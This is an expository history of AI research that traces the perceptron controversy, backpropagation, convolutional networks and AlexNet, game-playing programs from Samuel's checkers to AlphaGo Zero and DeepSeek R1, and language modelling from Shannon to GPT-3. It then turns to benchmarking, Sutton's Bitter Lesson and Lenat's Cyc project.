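Olazaran's interviews and documents show that most of the leading American groups had left neural network research before the book appeared, although the book is usually blamed for ending that research. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, wanted to train networks with two adjustable layers and recalled that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". In about 1965 he turned to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove noise or echoes from a signal. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same problem and began work on Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic AI. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language LISP. Nils Nilsson, a member of that group, says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that the field fell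 out of favour mainly because nobody could train networks with many layers.

Rosenblatt continued his neural network research with little money. The Office of Naval Research, his main and perhaps only sponsor, typically gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions on symbolic AI projects. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

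Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that Minsky and Papert's proofs did not force anyone to abandon neural networks altogether. In his view, people came to believe they did because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own authorities and funding, and a discredited rival helped to justify it. Minsky and Papert said that part of their motive was to stop money going to misleading work on neural networks.

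People also later revised the story in two ways. While symbolic AI was dominant, writers blamed Rosenblatt for overselling. He did make some extravagant statements to the press, but in 1962 he also published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons, including how to train extra layers and how to separate a figure from its background. Once neural networks were back in favour, Minsky and Papert had reason to play down their part. In 1981 Minsky had told an interviewer that there were once several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1988 Papert stressed that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons could do, and complained that AI researchers had appropriated it as proof that neural networks were universally bad. His essay in Daily Papert, *One AI or Many?*, retells the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences,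 one natural and one artificial.

Olazaran assumes, as a principle of method, that technical superiority can never explain who wins a scientific controversy, because the controversy itself settles which side is superior. His own interviews suggest otherwise. Widrow, Nilsson and Rosen all said that they could not train a second layer, and none of them was trying to help symbolic AI. They had a good reason to leave neural network research in 1966, but the evidence did not support the belief, common ten years later, that nobody would ever solve the problem.

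### The 1970s

A few people kept working on neural networks. Olazaran's list includes Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Most presented their work as brain science or psychology rather than AI. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered indifference and hostility from Minsky and Papert.

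The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that AI as a whole went through the "winter" that popular histories date from 1974 to 1980, so the decline of neural networks may not have been part of a general one. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he cites the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. It rose from 1,241 in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh thinks that cuts fell mainly on a few elite laboratories with military funding, whose members later wrote the memoirs. He dates the real winter to the end of the 1980s, and in a later column in the same magazine calls it a two-decade slump.

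Membership figures measure interest rather than funding, and Haigh offers them only as a first step. Still, they make it unlikely that researchers gave up neural networks because AI as a whole collapsed. The field was growing, but through approaches that, as Haigh writes in another column in Communications of the ACM, owed nothing to statistics or probability. A student who joined the field in 1975 would have found few people who could teach neural networks, even though it had plenty of researchers.

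### Backpropagation

The missing training rule was backpropagation, which requires a small change to the units. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect, and there is no way to tell whether it was an improvement. Replacing the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), solves this because every small change in a weight then produces a small change in the output.

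The simplest possible case is a chain with one input x, one hidden unit and one output unit. Let w be the weight from the input to the hidden unit and v the weight from the hidden unit to the output. Training on one example then takes four steps:

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit gives h = σ(wx), and the output unit gives y = σ(vh).
2. Compare y with the right answer t and compute the output unit's error signal, d = (t − y) × y(1 − y). The factor y(1 − y) is the slope of the curve, which measures how much the output responds to a change in the total.
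3. Pass the signal backwards. The hidden unit affects the result only through v, so its share of the error is e = d × v × h(1 − h).
4. Change each weight in proportion to the error signal at its far end and the activity at its near end. With step size η, v increases by ηdh and w by ηex.

With x = 1, w = 0.5, v = 1 and a right answer of 1, the network first gives h = 0.622 and y = 0.651. The error signals are d = 0.079 and e = 0.019. With a step size of 1, v becomes 1.049 and w becomes 0.519, which raises the output to 0.659. In a larger network, a hidden unit adds up the error signals from all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The same step can be repeated through any number of layers.

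The calculation applies the chain rule from school calculus, and it is valuable because it takes little computation. One could also measure each weight's effect on the error by changing the weights one at a time and rerunning the network after each change, but with a million weights that takes a million runs. Backpropagation calculates all million effects in one forward and one backward pass.

Several people found this method independently. Control engineers used very similar calculations from around 1960, about when Widrow was looking for such a method. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the backward calculation in his master's thesis on how rounding errors build up. He did not apply it to neural networks.

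Paul Werbos did see the connection. He told Olazaran that as a doctoral student at Harvard, in 1970 or 1971, he took the idea to Minsky and explained that it got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky was not interested. He told Olazaran that he remembered Werbos and had thought the method impractical because it was slow and likely to get stuck at a mediocre solution. Werbos's thesis committee would not accept a dissertation on training perceptrons, so in 1974 he presented the method mainly as a tool for forecasting, with an example from political science. He proposed the neural network application again in the early 1980s but did not get funding.

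David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France published similar methods in 1985. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that changed the field in 1986. Werbos believes the idea reached them by word of mouth. Rumelhart denied this and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Nothing in the record contradicts him, so on present evidence they rediscovered the method without help from Werbos's Harvard thesis, which had contained a solution twelve years earlier.

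The 1986 team did reuse other earlier work. They derived their rule by generalising one that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised in 1959 for single-layer networks. While neural networks were out of favour, that rule had stayed in use outside AI, in modems and telephone echo cancellers. The team's network closely resembled ones that Widrow had tried and failed to train. They had also read *Perceptrons*, and wrote that its pessimism about deeper networks was misplaced. Olazaran suggests that the book helped them by making clear which problem advocates of neural networks had to solve. Oregon State University's *Brief History of Perceptron Algorithm* describes how Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire revived Rosenblatt's original algorithm in 1999, in a form that combines the votes of many successive settings of the weights.

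### From Fukushima to AlexNet

Rosenblatt's perceptron could not recognise the same shape in a new position. Fukushima worked on this problem at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, drawing on what physiologists had found in the visual system of the cat. His Neocognitron of 1980 alternates two kinds of layer. Each unit in the first kind detects a small feature, such as a corner, and copies of each detector cover the whole image. Units in the second kind respond if any of several neighbouring detectors is active, so a small shift in the image makes little difference. Fukushima did not have backpropagation and trained the network with a rule that did not use labelled examples.

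LeCun, who has credited Fukushima's design, combined the repeated detectors with backpropagation. In 1989 he and six colleagues at Bell Labs trained such a "convolutional" network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Each detector in the first layer covered five by five pixels and was repeated in 64 positions. All 64 copies shared the same 25 weights, instead of needing 1,600 separate ones. Sharing weights lets a network learn from fewer examples and apply what it learns about a stroke in one corner to the rest of the image. The whole network had about 10,000 adjustable numbers and trained for three days on 7,291 images. It misread 5% of the test digits.

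Banks used later versions to read cheques in the 1990s. For photographs, however, most computer vision researchers preferred to design the feature detectors themselves and train only a simple classifier on top. Until about 2010, this approach usually gave better results.

The change came in an annual contest that began in 2010. It used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of millions that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had paid people over the internet to help label. Entrants received about 1.2 million of these photographs in a thousand categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the judges counted an error if none was right.

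| Year | Error of the winning entry | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet, a convolutional network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | convolutional network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | convolutional network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | convolutional network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. Trained with extra images, it had an error rate of 15.3% in the 2012 ImageNet competition, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from another team. Within two years nearly every serious entrant had switched to convolutional networks. The 2012 drop in error ended the argument over which method to use, whether or not it broke the earlier trend.

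### What AlexNet inherited

AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights, five of them convolutional, and about 60 million weights in all. The team trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors, which were designed for video games and carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Much of AlexNet was old, as a list of its ingredients and their origins shows.

| Ingredient | Origin | In 2012 |
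|---|---|---|
| Repeated local feature detectors | Fukushima, 1980 | old |
| Shared weights trained by backpropagation | LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | old |
| Units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it | Fukushima, 1969; back in use around 2010 | old, recently revived |
| Dropout: switching off random units during training, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them | Hinton's group, 2012 | new |
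| Program for training a network this large across two graphics processors | Krizhevsky | new, though others had already trained smaller convolutional networks on such chips |
| 1.2 million labelled photographs | ImageNet | missing before about 2009 |
| Cheap graphics processors that researchers could program easily | Nvidia and others | missing before about 2007 |

Most of AlexNet's design was already over twenty years old. By the standard used in the postcode example, AlexNet clearly descends from LeCun's network, since its team cited LeCun's work and included Hinton, his former postdoctoral supervisor. It was an incremental advance in a line of research that most of the field had ignored.

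The missing items in the last two rows mattered a great deal. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. LeCun's 1989 workstation performed about a million a second and would have needed some 16,000 years. One of the fastest supercomputers of that year, at two or three billion a second, would have needed more than five years. Nobody then had the photographs to train it on, either. Krizhevsky and his colleagues ended the introduction to their paper by predicting that their results would improve if they just waited for faster processors and larger datasets.

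### A failed idea, or one ahead of its hardware?

The history of neural networks can be read as the revival of a failed idea, or as the development of a sound idea that was impractical until computers became powerful enough. Which reading is right depends on the years being considered.

Hardware explains only a small part of the delay between 1969 and 1986. Papert, who was trying to belittle the revival, pointed out in 1988 that its famous demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow, but the exclusive-or network has only a handful of weights, and a thesis student could have trained it. If Papert was right, researchers lacked the training rule and a reason to look for it. The rule existed during this period, but in places where its potential users did not look.

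Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's Navy funding, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless at the time, even with more money. A reader commenting on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an engineering reason. An ordinary computer reuses one small piece of silicon for every calculation, whereas a machine built as a neural network needs separate circuits for its many connections, and silicon was extremely expensive. In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that simulating the brain would take about 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times more than the largest computer could then perform. He expected that much computing power to cost three million dollars by about 2015.

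The case that hardware held neural networks back is much stronger after 1989, although better techniques mattered too. In 2022 the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's postcode network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, instead of the original three days. Using the same small set of images, he then added techniques invented since 1989, such as dropout, and cut the error rate by about 60%. Researchers in 1989 could have benefited from those techniques immediately, but they might also have discovered them sooner if each experiment had taken 90 seconds.

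Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave the general argument a name in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Symbolic AI benefited from general-purpose computers, which carry out long sequences of varied instructions well, and from languages such as LISP. Neural networks need enormous numbers of identical multiplications, and the cheap chips that do this came from the video game market. Olazaran had noticed part of this in 1991, when he counted the digital computer among the factors that helped symbolic AI to win.

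The argument is persuasive for the years after 1989, but it is easy to overuse, because supporters of any unsuccessful method can say that the right hardware for it doesn't exist yet. Hooker's example of a current method that may be held back by hardware is the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 as an improvement on convolutional networks. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported in 2019 that capsule networks ran badly on existing chips, largely because the software for those chips had been tuned to the operations that popular networks already used. Because capsule networks run slowly, large experiments with them are expensive and few people run them, so it remains unclear whether they would beat convolutional networks on machines that suited them.

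## Two lines of work that grew by steps: game playing and language modelling

Game playing and language modelling are better examples of steady progress in AI than neural networks, which most researchers had dropped before interest revived. Researchers have worked on each in nearly every decade since 1950, and the latest systems still do recognisably the same job as the earliest. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, did early work on both. He described how a computer could play chess in 1950 and measured how well people can predict English text in 1951.

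### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he credits Shannon with the general method and notes that his basic program was much like one Christopher Strachey had described in 1952. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, assumed the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine, and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces the machine had and how freely they could move.

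Samuel added a way for the program to correct the weights without being told which moves were good. Looking several moves ahead usually gives a more trustworthy score than scoring the board as it stands, so the program stored its score for a position, looked ahead again on its next turn, and compared the two scores. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the program gave more weight to the features that had raised it. If the later score was lower, it did the reverse. The program could also practise against a second player with fixed weights. Whenever the program won, the second player took over its weights.

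After eight or ten hours of practice the program played better than Samuel did. But he had to supply the features, 38 in addition to the piece count, and he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also considered a neural network. He expected that approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but not soon, because the networks people could then build were tiny compared with an animal's. By 1967, as Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he had replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored combinations of features. The program played much better but still could not outplay masters.

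### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning researcher who now criticises language models, took Samuel's correction out of the checkers program and studied it on its own. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, names the program as the earliest and best-known use of the idea. He thought that nobody understood why it worked because people had only ever used it inside larger systems. In its simplest form the rule is:

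new V(now) = V(now) + α[V(next) − V(now)]

V is a prediction and α is a small step size. In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%. With α = 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises by 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.025, to 52.5%. The forecaster learns on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday's weather. On Saturday, the actual weather, 1 for rain or 0 for none, replaces the next prediction in the calculation.

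Sutton uses an example from a game to show why learning from a later estimate can work better than waiting for the true result. A new position leads to a familiar one that loses 90% of the time, but this time the player happens to win. Suppose the new position starts with an estimate of 0.5. A learner that uses only the result raises it to 0.55, which is a mistake because the win was luck. The temporal-difference rule correctly lowers it to 0.46, because the familiar position is worth only 0.1.

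For a neural network, the rule changes the weights w instead of a single number:

change in w = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Yₜ is the network's prediction at step t, and gₜ measures how much each weight affected that prediction, which backpropagation can calculate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a surprise corrects earlier predictions. With λ = 0.5, the second most recent prediction gets half as much correction as the latest, the one before that a quarter, and so on. Sutton proved that with λ = 1 and a weighted-sum predictor, the total change over a sequence is the same as under Widrow and Hoff's rule for single-layer networks. The method therefore drew on two pieces of work from about 1959.

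### TD-Gammon and the pause after it

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied the rule to backgammon. Each turn has 21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a program cannot look far ahead and has to judge positions well. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that estimated the likely outcome of each position, chose the move with the best estimate and learned by playing itself. It began with random weights, and its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for people.

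A network with 40 hidden units and only the positions of the pieces as input reached the level of Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, had learned from recorded expert games. The network's hidden units had developed something like useful features by themselves, as Samuel had wanted. But TD-Gammon greatly surpassed other programs only after Tesauro added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon. The former world champion Bill Robertie beat a later version by a single point in a 40-game session.

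Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) report in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that early attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice made the program explore. Others showed that similar learning rules could make a neural network's estimates diverge, and most of the field went back to weighted sums, the form Samuel had used in 1959. About twenty years passed before researchers widely combined neural networks with reinforcement learning again, so this line of work includes a revival too.

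### From Atari to Go

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used TD-Gammon as the starting point for DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Its network predicted the total future reward for each possible action. Training moved each prediction towards the reward just received plus the highest prediction for the next screen, which is a temporal-difference rule with rewards added. To keep the estimates stable, the team stored a million recent frames and trained on random samples of them, a technique from robotics research in the early 1990s.

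DQN's network was convolutional, like AlexNet, and the team reused AlexNet's code. They cropped the screen to a square because that code accepted only square images. They used the same design and settings for all seven games they tried, and DQN beat every earlier learning program on six and an expert human player on three.

Go was harder than chess, with about 250 legal moves a turn compared with 35. The best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that samples promising continuations and ignores many others. *Learning to Play* describes this as a paradigm shift, because generations of researchers had learned to make sure their programs tried every move. The method brought Go programs to a strong amateur level, but then progress stalled.

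*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined tree search with two convolutional networks. The team first trained a network to predict human moves from 30 million recorded positions. It got 57% right, compared with 44% for the best earlier predictor. They then improved a copy by self-play, making the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. They trained a second network on further self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

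At each step, the search follows the move with the highest score, which is the move's average value so far plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability that the move network gives the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. If P = 0.4, the bonus is proportional to 0.4 at first and to 0.1 after three tries, so the search turns to other moves unless this one has done well. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

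### What AlphaGo Zero kept

DeepMind announced the next program in *AlphaGo Zero: Starting from scratch* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). A comparison with the 2016 program shows how far the new one did start from scratch.

| Part | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 30 million positions | none |
| Input | stones and hand-designed features | stones only |
| Networks | one for moves, one for values | one for both |
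| Search | tree search with fast trial games to the end | tree search without trial games |
| Learning position values | from the results of self-play | from the results of self-play |

AlphaGo Zero started with random play. Its search usually chose much better moves than its network would have chosen alone, so the team trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's special-purpose chips, while its opponent used 48.

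A larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. Master used the same learning method and network design but began by training on human games and kept the hand-designed features, so this match comes closest to isolating the effect of those two human inputs.

AlphaGo Zero used no human game records, but its method built on earlier work. It kept tree search, value estimates and self-play, and its designers still gave it the rules and the symmetries of the board. Silver and Hassabis credit its strength mainly to the new algorithm, but the team's own tests suggest that the network's design also mattered a great deal. Switching to a deeper design from image recognition added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of games. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both kept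 Samuel's look-ahead, learned scoring and self-play, but they learned position values from the final results of games instead of correcting each score by the next, as his program did.

### From games to reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a similar model, R1. During training, the model attempts each mathematics or programming problem many times, and a program checks the answers. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a correct attempt scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. After some rescaling, these differences are used to make the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, this training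 raised the score on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

DeepSeek's researchers tried tree search, citing AlphaGo, but could not make it work at scale because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. They also did not use a separate network to estimate values. Despite its name, R1-Zero was therefore trained in a way that resembles the self-play stage of the 2016 AlphaGo more than anything in AlphaGo Zero. Both use a family of methods described in 1992 by Ronald Williams, who also co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper. R1-Zero also started from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, rather than from nothing.

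### Guessing the next letter

That language model belongs to the other line of work. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and revealed the right letter after each mistake. In one passage, the first guess was right for 89 of 129 letters (69%), counting spaces as letters. When the guesser could see the previous 100 letters, the rate rose to 80%.

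Shannon measured predictability in bits. If a predictor gives the right letter a probability *p*, its score for that letter is −log₂ *p*, which is one bit for a probability of a half and two bits for a quarter. He estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who can see the previous 100 letters. A predictor can also be used to compress text, because a receiver with an identical predictor needs only the corrections to reconstruct it. The same measure applies to predictions from a person, a table of letter frequencies or a neural network.

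| Predictor | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| All 27 symbols equally likely | 4.76 |
| Letter frequencies only | 4.03 |
| One preceding letter | 3.32 |
| Two preceding letters | 3.1 |
| Counts of three-word sequences, 1992 | 1.75 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 0.98 |
| Human guesser, Shannon's estimate | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The texts and character sets differ, so small gaps between results mean little. But the goal was stable enough for researchers to see how far they were from it. Around 1999 Mahoney, a computer scientist who worked on text compression, reanalysed Shannon's range and estimated that English has less than about 1.1 bits per character, a level no language model had yet reached. GPT-2 later got 0.98 on a test file that Mahoney had prepared from Wikipedia.

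### From counting to learning

The simplest language models, called n-gram models, predict a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting how often it has followed them. In the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", the word "the" occurs three times, followed twice by "cat" and once by "mat". After "the", a two-word model therefore gives "cat" a probability of 2/3 and "mat" a probability of 1/3, which correspond to 0.58 and 1.58 bits to encode each word.

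It gives "dog" a probability of zero, which is wrong. One crude fix is to add one to the number of times each word in the vocabulary has followed "the". With a vocabulary of eight words, including "dog", the probability of "cat" becomes 3/11 and that of "dog" becomes 1/11. Researchers spent decades on better fixes of this kind.

Linguists mostly lost interest in such models after Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that probability could not explain grammar. Engineers working on speech recognition, especially at IBM, began using them in the 1970s because a recogniser has to choose between phrases that sound alike.

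Even with corrections, models that count word sequences are limited because nearly every long sequence is new. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues in Montreal pointed out in 2003 that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 possible sequences of ten words. Their neural network turned each word into a list of numbers and learned those numbers together with the prediction. Words used in similar ways ended up with similar numbers, so training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also improved predictions for a sentence about a dog running in a room. On a standard collection of American English, the network's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 252 equally likely words, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. The gain was modest, and the method needed a lot of computing. Training on a larger collection of news took three weeks on 40 processors.

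### The transformer and the GPT series

By 2014 the strongest language networks read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Researchers in Bengio's group added "attention", which let a translation network look back at particular words in the original sentence. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which kept attention and removed the running summary.

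Attention works roughly like this:

1. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, which researchers call the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares a word's query with the keys of the words it is allowed to see, and gets a score for each.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in those proportions and passes the result to the next layer.

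In Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, the query for "pen" might score 2 with "box", 1 with "in" and 0 with "the", if we ignore the other words. Raising *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's new representation of "pen" therefore consists largely of information about the box. The scores come from numbers that backpropagation adjusts, so nobody writes them by hand.

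During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors far better than processing them in order. The Google team tested the transformer on translation tasks from an existing public contest, and it beat the best earlier results with much less training.

OpenAI applied the design to Shannon's task. Its first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million adjustable weights and needed extra training for each task. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could attempt some tasks without extra training. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. The three models had nearly the same design and differed mainly in size and training text. Later links are harder to trace. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training data when it released the model in 2023.

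From Shannon to GPT-3, researchers kept the same task and measure but replaced the whole mechanism. GPT-3 uses learned word representations, as earlier neural models did, but it shares only the task and the measure with n-gram models. More of the earlier methods survived in game playing, where AlphaGo Zero still looked ahead and scored positions.

### Contests with a single score

A fixed measure helps only if people apply it to the same material. In the early 1970s the American defence research agency, DARPA, paid several teams to build systems that understood speech. Each team chose its own subject, such as travel budgets or facts about ships, so nobody could compare the results exactly. From the mid-1980s DARPA had all teams train their systems on the same recordings, and a government standards laboratory tested the systems on recordings not used in training. The score was the number of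 wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. If someone says ten words and the program gets one wrong and leaves out another, the error rate is 20%.

Shared tests allow small improvements to add up. A team that cuts the error rate from 20% to 19% can demonstrate the improvement, and its rivals can adopt the change without accepting the theory behind it. Researchers later adopted shared tests for translation, image recognition and Atari games too.

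Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarking transformed the field. Drawing on interviews, archives and computational analysis, they describe AI before the late 1980s as a set of camps that could not agree on what counted as progress. Benchmarks let researchers avoid that argument and gave newcomers a clear target. The drawback, in their view, was a "monoculture". A single accuracy score does not reward other qualities, such as the ability to explain an answer or low energy use, and ever-larger deep learning models crowded out other approaches that researchers were exploring in the 2000s.

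The first half of this argument fits language modelling well, although computers also became vastly faster over the same years, and the two causes are hard to separate. Koch and Peterson go too far when they write that deep learning's takeover involved no major intellectual advance. Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 postcode network and the AlphaGo Zero tests both show large gains from better design. The narrowing is real, but a benchmark can also help an unpopular method gain acceptance, as when AlexNet won over a hostile field because its score was public. A benchmark does little for a method that needs years of work before it scores well.

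### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a general rule from seventy years of such results. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but the gains level off and a simpler method that makes better use of computing power overtakes their program. He thinks they keep making this mistake because a project lasts only a few years, during which the available computing power seems roughly fixed. He expects two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with more computing power. His examples include chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers.

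Sutton's argument only partly supports the view that AI research accumulates. If he is right, general methods accumulate, but most of what individual researchers build into their programs is later discarded. TD-Gammon and the Go programs fit this pattern closely. Tesauro's hand-made features helped TD-Gammon in the 1990s, and by 2017 DeepMind did better with AlphaGo Zero, which used none. But DeepMind's researchers got to AlphaGo Zero by first building a program that learned from human games.

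The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in an essay, *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the successful systems still contained human knowledge. In a convolutional network, for example, people decided in advance that a feature should count as the same wherever it appears in the image. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems still build in, so the two men disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

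The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computing power keep outperforming other approaches, but asks for which problems this holds. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate millions of useful games without help. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are similar. Nobody has an easy and reliable way to score how well a school is run or whether a theory is interesting, so the history of games is weak evidence of how far the same methods will go on such problems.

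### Choosing the winners

All of these examples share a selection bias. Anyone who starts with AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3 and works backwards is bound to find predecessors, but this doesn't show that later research built on most earlier AI work.

If there were a hundred methods in 1960, and each had an even chance of finding someone to continue it at each of five stages, about three would survive. A historian who studied only those three would find an unbroken chain of increments behind each and might conclude that AI research is cumulative, although the rest had died out. Even the histories here include discarded work, such as Samuel's scoring tables, the chess knowledge that Sutton describes and the many repairs to n-gram counts.

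Evidence from the time is less open to this objection. Tesauro reported in 1995 that his TD-Gammon networks kept improving as he gave them more hidden units and more training games. This turned out to matter a great deal, but most of his colleagues took TD-Gammon for a special case. A fairer test of accumulation would start with the work the field was doing at some earlier date, successful or not, and follow it forwards. In 1980, most of that work was symbolic AI.

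## Symbolic AI: what was lost and what was kept

Symbolic AI needed both a large stock of facts and good methods for reasoning with them. The largest attempt to supply the facts, a project called Cyc, produced very little that other researchers now use. Far more of the methods are still in use. Search algorithms, constraint solvers and proof checkers all came from symbolic AI or neighbouring work in logic, and some of the largest mathematical projects that AI completed in 2026 depended on a proof checker.

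### Writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American companies had set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. His earlier programs, including Eurisko, had stopped making interesting discoveries once they used up the knowledge he had put into them. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, had a related weakness, which Lenat liked to illustrate with the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots. Doctors know that cars don't catch measles, but no medical textbook mentions it. Lenat concluded that programs fail because they lack common sense, and that people would have to write that knowledge down for them.

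Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains why he did not expect a machine to pick up common sense by reading. He argued that a program needs common sense to understand a text and can only learn things close to what it already knows. One of his examples was Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. Lenat set out to write down what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. He planned for his staff to enter about a million statements by hand, and he expected that from the mid-1990s the system would know enough to learn the rest from text.

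One of these statements is "You have to be awake to eat." Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Cyc stores them in a logical notation. In a simplified form, the rule that a thing is smaller than whatever contains it would be:

`(implies (inside ?A ?B) (smallerThan ?A ?B))`

The question marks show where the program can substitute any object. Suppose it also has the facts that toy boxes are larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. It can then work out which pen the sentence means:

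1. Assume that "pen" means a writing pen, and put the box for ?A and the writing pen for ?B.
2. The rule now implies that the box is smaller than the writing pen.
3. This contradicts a stored fact, so reject the assumption.
4. Try "playpen" instead. The rule implies that the box is smaller than the playpen, which agrees with the stored facts.

Most common-sense statements have exceptions. People can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. However, a heart surgeon can see a heart, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness. Lenat's team therefore assigned each statement to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as enough light to see by. They had more trouble with statements that nobody had thought to enter. An early version of Cyc included the fact that bronze is still bronze after it melts, and inferred that a melted bronze statue is still a statue.

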